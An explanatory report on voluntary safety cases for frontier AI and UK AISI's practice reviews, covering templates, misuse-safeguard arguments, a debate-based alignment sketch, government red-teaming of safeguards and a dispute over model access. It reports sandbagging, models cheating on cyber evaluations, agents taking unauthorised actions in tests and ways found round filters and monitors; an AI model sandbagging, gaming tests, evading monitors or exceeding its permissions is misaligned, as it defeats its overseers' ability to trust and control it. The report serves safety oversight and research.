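# Practice reviews of voluntary frontier AI safety cases before the law requires them

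## What a practice review is and why it comes before the law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence write them, and in some of these industries a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. In the last few years AI companies, academics and governments have tried to adapt the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of such models, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A developer that shows its safety case to a British government reviewer therefore does so by choice. A practice review is a critique of a safety case, or of a draft, that a developer has voluntarily shared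 or published, and no legal decision depends on the result.

Safety cases came out of a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), companies in energy or transport mostly showed that their products were safe by following design rules. Critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the company makes a convincing argument that it isn't. A list of tests passed or good practices followed doesn't count as a safety case, because the company still has to explain why they show that the risk is acceptable.

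Definitions of a safety case vary a little. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for one particular application and setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety and law researchers at York, use the phrase "acceptably safe". Under that wording, somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable before anybody can judge whether a company has met the standard.

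### A very small safety case

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about painkillers. (The chain, the chatbot and all the numbers are invented.) There is one hazard to deal with, which is that the chatbot tells an adult to take more paracetamol than the label allows. The company writes this:

- Top-level claim: on this website, for adults who ask in English, and until the company next changes the model, fewer than one in 10,000 questions about dose ends with the customer reading an over-the-limit answer.
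- Sub-claim about the model: it writes an over-the-limit answer to fewer than one dose question in 100. Evidence: testers asked it 3,000 dose questions and got 12 such answers.
- Sub-claim about the filter: a separate program, which compares the numbers in each answer with the label, blocks at least 99 in 100 of the over-the-limit answers. Evidence: staff wrote 1,000 over-the-limit answers by hand, and the filter blocked 996.
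- Argument: a customer reads a bad answer only if the model writes one and the filter then misses it, and 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The top-level claim contains an objective (one in 10,000) and a scope (this website, adults, English, this version of the model), and the company has promised nothing outside that scope.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 1,000 answers that staff wrote by hand may not resemble the model's own mistakes. Staff probably wrote things like "take 12 tablets a day", which is easy to catch for a program that looks for numbers. The model may instead write "have two more whenever the pain comes back", which sets no daily total for the filter to check. A doubt like this, which breaks or weakens a step in the argument if it holds, is called a defeater. If the filter misses half of the model's real mistakes, about one dose question in 500 gets a wrong answer that passes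 the filter (12/3,000 × 1/2), which is twenty times the promised rate.

The company could reply by running the 12 real mistakes through the filter. Blocking all 12 would be limited evidence that the filter catches 99 in 100, because a filter that misses one mistake in five would still have about a 7% chance of doing so. To support the 99 in 100 figure at the usual 95% confidence, the company would need to test roughly 300 real mistakes with none missed. At the rate its testers saw mistakes, finding that many would take some 75,000 questions.

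A reviewer might also ask where the objective came from. If customers ask a million dose questions a year, a rate just under one in 10,000 still means nearly a hundred bad answers, and the company hasn't explained why that is acceptable.

### Who does what, and what a reviewer can conclude

Usually the developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), draw this as a loop in which the writer sends the case to a red team, whose job is to attack it. The red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. A regulator often both reviews the case and decides. In a practice review, the reviewer can only send the case back to the developer.

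Reviewers mainly check whether the top-level claim would follow if every sub-claim were true, and whether the evidence is good enough to believe the sub-claims. Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should verify some of the evidence themselves, for instance by repeating selected tests, and should question the objective when the developer chose it.

After that, a reviewer can conclude that the case justifies its claim, justifies only a weaker or narrower one, or fails. In the pharmacy example, a fair conclusion would be that the company has shown that the rate is below one in 100, but not that it is below one in 10,000. The conclusion is about the argument, so a reviewer who rejects the case hasn't found that the chatbot is dangerous, and the filter may still be excellent.

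Reviewers can also accept a safety case's conclusion but doubt some of the reasoning behind it. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage work or act on misaligned goals, along with two reviews of it, one by an internal team and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both sets of reviewers endorsed the company's estimate of the risk but raised doubts about some of its arguments and evidence.

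### The UK institute

The government body that comes up most often in this subject is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The British government set it up in November 2023, and it is a research directorate in the government's science department. It tests models, studies ways of reducing risk and publishes some of its findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it is "not a regulator". It does not seem to want to be one, since its staff disclaim any attempt to mandate requirements for developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

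AISI sees only what developers agree to show it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of AISI's pre-release testing, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Politico reported that the White House had asked American labs to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A company or its government could presumably withdraw a draft safety case just as easily, and a draft may contain things that the company is much less keen to share.

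### Templates, published cases and drafts

People use "working on safety cases with developers" for at least three activities, and they teach reviewers rather different things.

One is writing a template, which is a safety case with its claims laid out and gaps where the evidence should go. AISI staff did this for the argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). Deleting all the numbers from the pharmacy's case would turn it into a template. Template writers learn which claims a case needs and which links between them are weak. They don't practise weighing evidence, because there is no real system and so no evidence. The hand-written answers that defeated the filter sub-claim would never have come up.

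Reviewing a published case is a different exercise, which anyone can do without permission. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes one such review. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the nonprofit SaferAI, each spent about a day a week on it for three months, none of them on behalf of a government. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers had real evidence to weigh, but they couldn't fill in what the company had left out. They couldn't even establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety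 case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

In the third activity, the developer gives reviewers a draft and helps them review it. METR reviewed the Anthropic report this way. The draft went through several rounds of revision, and METR saw evidence that the published report doesn't contain. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their threat models (their accounts of how harm could happen) and supported changes in how the company trains its models. Reviewers of a draft can ask the question that reviewers of a published case have to leave open. But they lose some distance from the text, since by the last round they are partly judging a document they helped to shape.

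All three differ from testing a model, which AISI is best known for. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests of leading models in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. A tester gives the model tasks and records what it does. The results can go into a safety case as evidence, and a reviewer may want to run some of the tests again. But the reviewer's main job is to judge whether the results, together with everything else in the case, are enough. The pharmacy's testers could have asked another 3,000 questions, counted the bad answers perfectly, and still not noticed that the filter had only been tested on mistakes made up by staff. AISI's years of testing are good preparation for judging evidence, but they don't by themselves give anyone experience of judging an argument.

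### Why practise early

A regulator that receives its first safety case on the day the law takes effect will have no experience judging one. Buhl and colleagues consider it a core lesson from other industries that safety cases need a capable reviewer, because errors and confirmation bias can otherwise badly distort them. They expect the problem to be worse for frontier AI. Experts disagree about what an adequate case would look like, so the reviewer has to use judgement instead of applying a settled standard, and people mostly acquire judgement through practice. Buhl and colleagues propose setting up provisional bodies that start by giving advice and feedback and later gain the power to decide.

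*Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument for starting early. AISI staff acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. They still thought it crucial to start sketching such cases and informally looking for flaws in them, because they expected many of the lessons to carry over even if the technical details changed.

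Developers need the practice as well. Anthropic described its pilot report as practice for obligations that its own safety policy might later impose, and in October 2025 it knew of no other developer that had prepared a complete document of this type. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, but still described proper safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Commons committee also listed the lack of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

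The opposing worry is that the safety cases available to practise on aren't good enough. In February 2025 AISI staff wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". The arguments developers can make reasonably well are mostly inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to replace these, as models become more capable, with arguments that safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted, for which there are no well-established methods. A reviewer who has seen only inability arguments has therefore practised only on the easy ones. Reviewers who have read many weak cases may also overrate one that is only slightly better. AISI called experience with less capable models "helpful but insufficient", which seems about right.

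A company also gains some credibility from announcing that government experts have reviewed its safety case, even if the experts were unimpressed. Critics of safety cases in older industries have long complained that they produce false assurance. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Anthropic showed some awareness of the risk of false assurance when it chose the name "risk report", on the grounds that "safety case" might imply that it had reached a level of risk fixed in advance.

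These two worries need different remedies. Developers get credit mainly from verdicts, so reviewers can limit it by publishing their objections in full and declining to award a pass, if the developer lets them publish. Low standards are harder to guard against. A weak case is decent training material if somebody can later show the reviewers what they missed, but otherwise they may only learn to feel comfortable with weak cases.

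Still, the argument for practising early looks stronger. Waiting does not improve the first cases that developers submit, and it means reviewers see their first weak case when a legal decision depends on it.

### What the public record contains

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a review of a complete safety case that a developer submitted to it. At the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute listed three posts on its website under the heading of safety cases, none of which was a review of a submitted case: the 2024 plan, the announcement of the template on hacking skills, and the 2025 explainer on how developers might use safety cases.

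The detailed public reviews come from outside government. Barrett and colleagues identify METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as close to their own work. Most of the evidence on how practice reviews actually go therefore comes from a few exercises by nonprofits and academics, whose access and reasons for taking part differed from those of a government institute.

AISI may well have reviewed more than it has published. In August 2024 it reported research collaborations with two unnamed frontier AI labs on safety case sketches. Where a collaboration was sensitive, AISI said it aimed to extract the components and lessons suitable for wider publication.

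## What the UK institute has practised with developers

In public, AISI's staff have written safety cases for hypothetical AI systems and attacked the safeguards of real ones. The first safety case they wrote was about hacking.

### The template on hacking skills

The template that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published in November 2024 lets a developer argue that a model is too weak to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Three of the seven authors, including Goemans and Buhl, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the other four worked at AISI. None worked for a developer, and the AI system in the template is hypothetical. In the post announcing the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, AISI staff wrote that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

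The developer starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method of attack and a target. It then chooses proxy tasks, which are test tasks that stand in for the real attack, and decides on the settings in which the system will attempt them. One branch of the argument runs like this:

- Top claim: deploying the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
- Conventional attacks: the system creates no such risk through techniques that defenders already know. (A parallel claim covers novel attacks. Nobody can list those in advance, so the developer offers monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.)
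- Risk model: the system can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.
- Proxy task: the system can't lift the non-expert above the apprentice threshold on a set of puzzles about finding weaknesses in code.
- Evaluation setting: in an automated test, with a person on hand to prompt and guide the system, it scored below that threshold.
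- Evidence: the scores, and an independent review of how the testers ran the test.

The technical non-expert is someone such as a data analyst, and the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks. The solver of each puzzle has to find a hidden string, so a program can mark the answer.

Suppose apprentices without AI solve 20 of 50 puzzles on average, and the system and its human helper solve 14 (these numbers are invented). The branch needs both this lower score and every step that connects the scores to a power station. The template has a side-claim for each step, such as that the puzzles predict skill on real infrastructure, and most of a reviewer's work is on these side-claims.

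### Where to object

The score of 14 depends on how hard the testers tried and how much computing the system could use. Models often do better with improved prompts, extra tools or further training on the task, and the template calls for testers to keep improving these until the gains tail off. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the caps changes how difficult a task it can solve. If the system solves 14 puzzles on a small computing budget and 22 on a large one, the case fails even though the developer reported every score correctly. A reviewer should ask for scores at several budgets and check whether they are still rising at the largest.

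AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating normally raises a model's score, so an inability argument errs on the safe side until the developer strikes out the cheated puzzles. The reviewer then has to ask whether the model could have solved them honestly. The template deals with the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. It says models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. As a check, it suggests training the model on worked solutions, which should bring out a hidden ability, but it acknowledges that poor solutions might not.

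The threshold of 20 is based on how apprentices performed in a study, and people in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. If the apprentices make less effort, they solve fewer puzzles, which lowers the threshold and makes the test stricter. But if the testers measure how well non-experts do with the system's help, low effort by the non-experts makes the system look less useful than it is, which helps the developer. The developer could also recruit unusually good apprentices, which would raise the threshold and make the test easier to pass. So a reviewer needs to know who took part and what they had to gain by doing well.

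The template lists two further defeaters at this level. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on, and an overall score may not reflect everything the system can do. For example, the 14 solved puzzles could include every one that resembles the software in a water plant.

The choice of risk model is probably the step that most deserves an objection. The template lets a developer concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, on the grounds that a system that can't enable the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that a system that helps experts would usually help non-experts too. A system could give hints that are too terse for a data analyst but very useful to someone with ten years' experience, and this branch of the argument would miss it. It would also miss a system that left an attacker's skill unchanged but let them attack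 fifty times as many targets. The template lists the problem of scale as a question for further research.

They also point out that they treat each claim as either true or false, whereas a developer would have some level of confidence in each. If a branch rests on six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold is about 74%.

AISI staff wrote in 2024 that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. A developer would struggle to make the template's inability argument for such a model, though it may still work for weaker ones.

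AISI invited developers to apply the template to real systems and offered to work with them, but it hasn't published a completed version. Google DeepMind's researchers adopted this form of safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They planned to justify deployments with an inability case while a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and with a case about mitigations once it has them.

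### Safety cases that depend on safeguards

OpenAI gave up the inability argument for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as if it could, as a precaution. The argument for releasing the model then had to be that safeguards would stop people from misusing it.

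In February 2025, AISI had published guidance on this kind of argument, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, with a template of questions for developers to answer. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. AISI recommended having outsiders critique that justification. It consulted developers while writing the principles and drew on its own tests of real safeguards, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the template does not include any developer's answers.

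Three months later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) worked through the whole argument for a hypothetical developer. Its six authors came from AISI, the nonprofit Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None came from a developer, and they had no results from a real system.

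Their developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes. It then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people expected to attempt the harm in a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards increase the time a novice needs to reach the same chance of success. If the novice could get r requests answered in a certain time without safeguards, the novice now needs that time plus the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

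Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year make an attempt, half of them would work for 30 days, and an unprotected assistant gives anyone who works that long a 5% chance of success. That makes 20 × 1/2 × 5% = 0.5 successes a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only one person in ten would keep going for 90, successes fall to 0.1 a year. If 0.02 a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.08, which meets a limit of 0.1. But if three in ten would keep going for 90 days, the assistant adds 0.28, nearly three times the limit, even though the red team's results are the same.

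The red team measured the 60 days, but the "one in ten" came from asking experts, as did much of the other evidence in the example case. In four places, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", including for the claims that the test requests are representative and that the model's parameters are conservative. A reviewer should ask how many experts there were, how far apart their answers were and whether they saw each other's answers before giving their own.

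Another claim is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. The evidence is the developer's own policy of doing so. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk takes three months to pass the limit after the safeguards suddenly fail, so a month would be soon enough. But a policy is weak evidence that a company will act that quickly, and records of how long past fixes took would be better. Clymer and colleagues do suggest that developers practise their response before release. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say the approach fits badly where somebody could do serious harm with only a few requests.

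### An alignment case with visible gaps

In May 2025 AISI staff also attempted a much harder argument, that a system able to cause disaster wouldn't choose to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is about a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. All four authors worked at AISI, and two also had posts elsewhere. No developer took part.

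The company in the sketch trains the agent through debates, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who gets the reward. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible;
- an agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases;
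- the fraction stays small in use, because training continues;
- errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is more demanding than it looks because the authors assume the worst about each error. If the agent takes 20,000 steps in a run and gets one in 1,000 wrong (again, the numbers are invented), it makes 20 errors. The company would have to show that even 20 errors chosen to do the most damage together would not be enough.

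The sketch has large gaps, which the authors label. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and the authors don't know how to get robust evidence that this hasn't happened. They think this is the main way training could go wrong, but they call that view "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They also leave a box blank under the claim that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate won't change its outcome. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument from the sketch.

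Writing a document like this is good practice in specifying evidence, because the authors had to decide whether each claim needs a mathematical proof, an experiment on human judges or a technique that nobody has invented yet. Reviewing it gives less practice in finding gaps, because the authors have already marked them.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this whole line of work, including a 2025 AISI sketch of a control argument (that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to do harm). They say it mostly produces justifications after development, whereas established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism seems fair for the hacking template but less so for the misuse example, in which the red team keeps attacking after release and the developer has to respond.

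AISI announced no further template or sketch on its blog between June 2025 and late October 2026, but other researchers have continued to write them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a set of reusable templates and a case study of a system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. That system is very different from a frontier model, but its reviewers can at least observe how it behaves.

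### Work on real safeguards

While its staff were writing about hypothetical developers, AISI was also testing real safeguards alongside the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British partners.

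Both companies described the results on 12 September 2025. Only Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), directly discusses evidence requirements and threat models. It credits government staff with an outside perspective on evidence requirements, monitoring after deployment and rapid response. It says that they tested Anthropic's assumptions and helped in "identifying areas where additional evidence may be needed" to support the company's threat models. It doesn't give an example of an assumption Anthropic dropped or evidence it added. The statement is credible, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing it, but it doesn't show what AISI or CAISI considers good evidence.

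Anthropic gives much more detail about access. Government testers received versions of its models with and without safeguards, details of how the safeguards work, a record of known weaknesses, internal "safeguards reports" and the scores its filters gave each attempt. The testers found several ways round the filters, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching the fault.

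OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers AISI's work on safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025 AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't mention any advice on evidence requirements, but AISI's attacks supplied some of the evidence, because OpenAI used a set of them both to improve its monitoring and to measure it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept any attacks aside for the measurement, which a reviewer would want to know. In Clymer and colleagues' misuse example, the developer keeps the red team's queries out of training, apart from routine patching, so that the safeguards don't just learn the red team's habits.

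OpenAI also reports AISI's conclusion, which is a small safety argument. By the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many warnings while developing it. A malicious user doing the same would therefore probably attract attention and lose the account. An outsider should find it even harder, because AISI's testers had inside information and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. But the argument covers only people who develop an attack themselves. Somebody who gets a finished attack from another person would set off far fewer warnings, which is why the developer in the misuse example searches the internet and black markets for existing attacks.

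CAISI's part of the work shows how a claim about safeguards can fail even when each safeguard seems to hold. Its experts found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online, and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. They then combined the weaknesses with a different type of attack and succeeded about half the time. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case tests account bans separately from the other safeguards and then adds up the delays, so a reviewer of that case should ask whether anybody had attacked the whole system at once. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A record like that would support a claim about response times, although a report from a friendly government team is easier to act on than an attack already under way.

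The governments' own statements add little. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore wrote nearly all of the public account, and neither mentions refusing a request for evidence. AISI has continued this kind of work where developers allow it. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, and in July it described attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

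### Skills that the work does and doesn't train

Somebody who has written the hacking template should be good at recognising argument forms. When they see a score of 14 out of 50, they will recognise the test as a proxy for a real attack and look for the claim that the two are alike. They should also be good at specifying evidence, since a template consists largely of descriptions of evidence that others must supply. AISI's red-teamers have a third skill, finding out whether a safeguard works when they have generous access to it.

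Checking a developer's evidence is different from producing your own. If AISI runs the 50 puzzles, it knows how many attempts it made and which it discarded. If the developer runs them, the reviewer sees a score of 14 and has to find out whether earlier runs scored higher, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether the transcripts match the table. None of the templates or sketches contains a result that reviewers could practise checking.

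Finding what a developer left out is harder still. People who draft a template write the side-claims themselves and know where the gaps are. A developer may leave something out because it is a trade secret or because nobody at the company thought of it, and the document will look equally complete either way. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* faced this problem. AISI's staff may have had some practice at it in private, since Anthropic's "safeguards reports" were written about real systems. Anthropic says that the reports helped testers decide where to attack, but doesn't say whether it asked anyone to judge them as arguments.

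## Which safety cases reach reviewers and which do not

Developers decide who reads their safety cases, and by late 2026 they had published only a handful. Few are called "safety cases", but each contains an evidence-based argument about the risk from a particular model.

- Anthropic has published the most: its pilot sabotage report of October 2025, an Alignment Risk Update for its Mythos Preview model, and another update in the system card for Mythos 5.2. (A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the latest update as a "delta", which suggests that a reviewer would need the earlier assessment as well.
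- Google DeepMind has published its case on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed.
- OpenAI wrote a risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. METR advised on it and released a summary of its advice, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).
- Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but apparently nothing like a safety case.
- Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, all Chinese, had not published even a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

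A safety framework describes what a company will test and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It covers all the company's models, so it contains no argument that any one of them is safe. OpenAI (2026) published one such document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU.

METR has also written something close to a safety case, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write while reasoning, and told it how they use and monitor AI internally. Reviewers of the report would be checking an evaluator's argument rather than a developer's. Still, Meta's participation shows that a company may be willing to share sensitive evidence without having published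 an argument of its own.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI may soon write many more safety cases than it publishes. In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, it asks for safety documentation on every frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Full safety cases remain an aspiration because OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, given the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

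That seems a fair reason. An aircraft maker can usually draw on long experience with similar parts, but a training run may give a model abilities that its predecessors lacked, which makes tests of the old model poor evidence about the new one. The model also keeps changing while the argument is in force, so a team could have a noticeably more capable model within days of finishing its safety documentation.

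The documentation has to cover several kinds of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Alignment training: the team reviews its data and tunes its graders, uses AI agents to repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: the team secures the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) and the systems that host it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
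- Monitoring: the team runs monitors designed to catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Somebody else then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case and the replies go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

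The dissent report is the closest thing in these guidelines to a practice review. It would also be excellent training material for outsiders. A government reviewer could read the safety case and write down objections before opening the dissent report to see what OpenAI's own staff had found.

But OpenAI hasn't promised to show these documents to any government. 卜 reports that auditors and an internal oversight body should have access, and that OpenAI should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. Neither commitment requires OpenAI to show AISI the safety case for a training run that had no serious incident. 卜 also writes that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the discussion to later stages. It covers alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against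 misuse once the public can use it.

### What developers choose

The companies that volunteer are mostly those that already put some effort into safety. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic ranked highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. These are also the three companies that have written something close to a safety case. The overlap is partly circular, because the experts also graded transparency and outside testing. Even so, a mandate covering all nine would add six companies whose safety cases nobody outside seems to have read.

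Reviewers can assess a safety case only if the company has written one and shared it. Testing a model, by contrast, doesn't always require the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all for models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, without any company involvement.

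A developer that takes part still chooses which model to write about. The OpenAI document that METR advised on, for example, covers a downloadable model rather than the company's main commercial product. A company may also prefer to write about a fairly weak model, for which an inability argument still works. The models that most need scrutiny may be ones the company uses internally and hasn't released, which is why METR's access to such models in early 2026 was valuable.

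The developer also chooses which risk a safety case covers. Anthropic's reports and Google DeepMind's case are about models that might misbehave on their own initiative. A detailed case about misuse is harder to publish because it would have to describe which attacks get past the safeguards and what a criminal could learn by using them. AISI has seen some such material in private, including Anthropic's safeguards reports, so its staff may have had more varied practice than academics. But a reviewer who gets a convincing case about sabotage still doesn't know whether the company has an argument about biological weapons, or what that argument is.

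Timing also matters, because a draft contains only what the company knew when it wrote it. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. A reviewer who had received a safety case at the end of that review would have lacked the most important evidence against it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

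Late drafts have a different drawback for reviewers who want practice, because by then the developer's staff have usually fixed the obvious mistakes and its lawyers may have removed some of the more interesting admissions.

### The dispute over access to models

In September 2026, AISI learned how easily it could lose access to a model. It had often tested Anthropic's models early, including checking whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 tended to sabotage research. In the summer it even tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected US organisations after a US government review, as eWeek noted.

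Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model. Comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic gave no public reason. Its announcement said that the model was available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration.

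Another possible reason is that AISI had recently embarrassed Anthropic. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them by agents running Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the episode. Withholding models from testers who find problems would be a very worrying form of selection, but no public evidence shows that this was Anthropic's motive. AISI had also found unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release in September.

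A clearer explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. If the policy was already in force at the start of the month, it would explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. It would fit the early test of GPT-6 Astra only if US agencies had finished testing that model first.

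Reporters understood the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models named in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so any pre-release testing by AISI had to have happened before then. Neither company confirmed to the press what it had withheld.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and Reuters and The Straits Times relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that early testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan was "very confident" of access to the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would be permanent.

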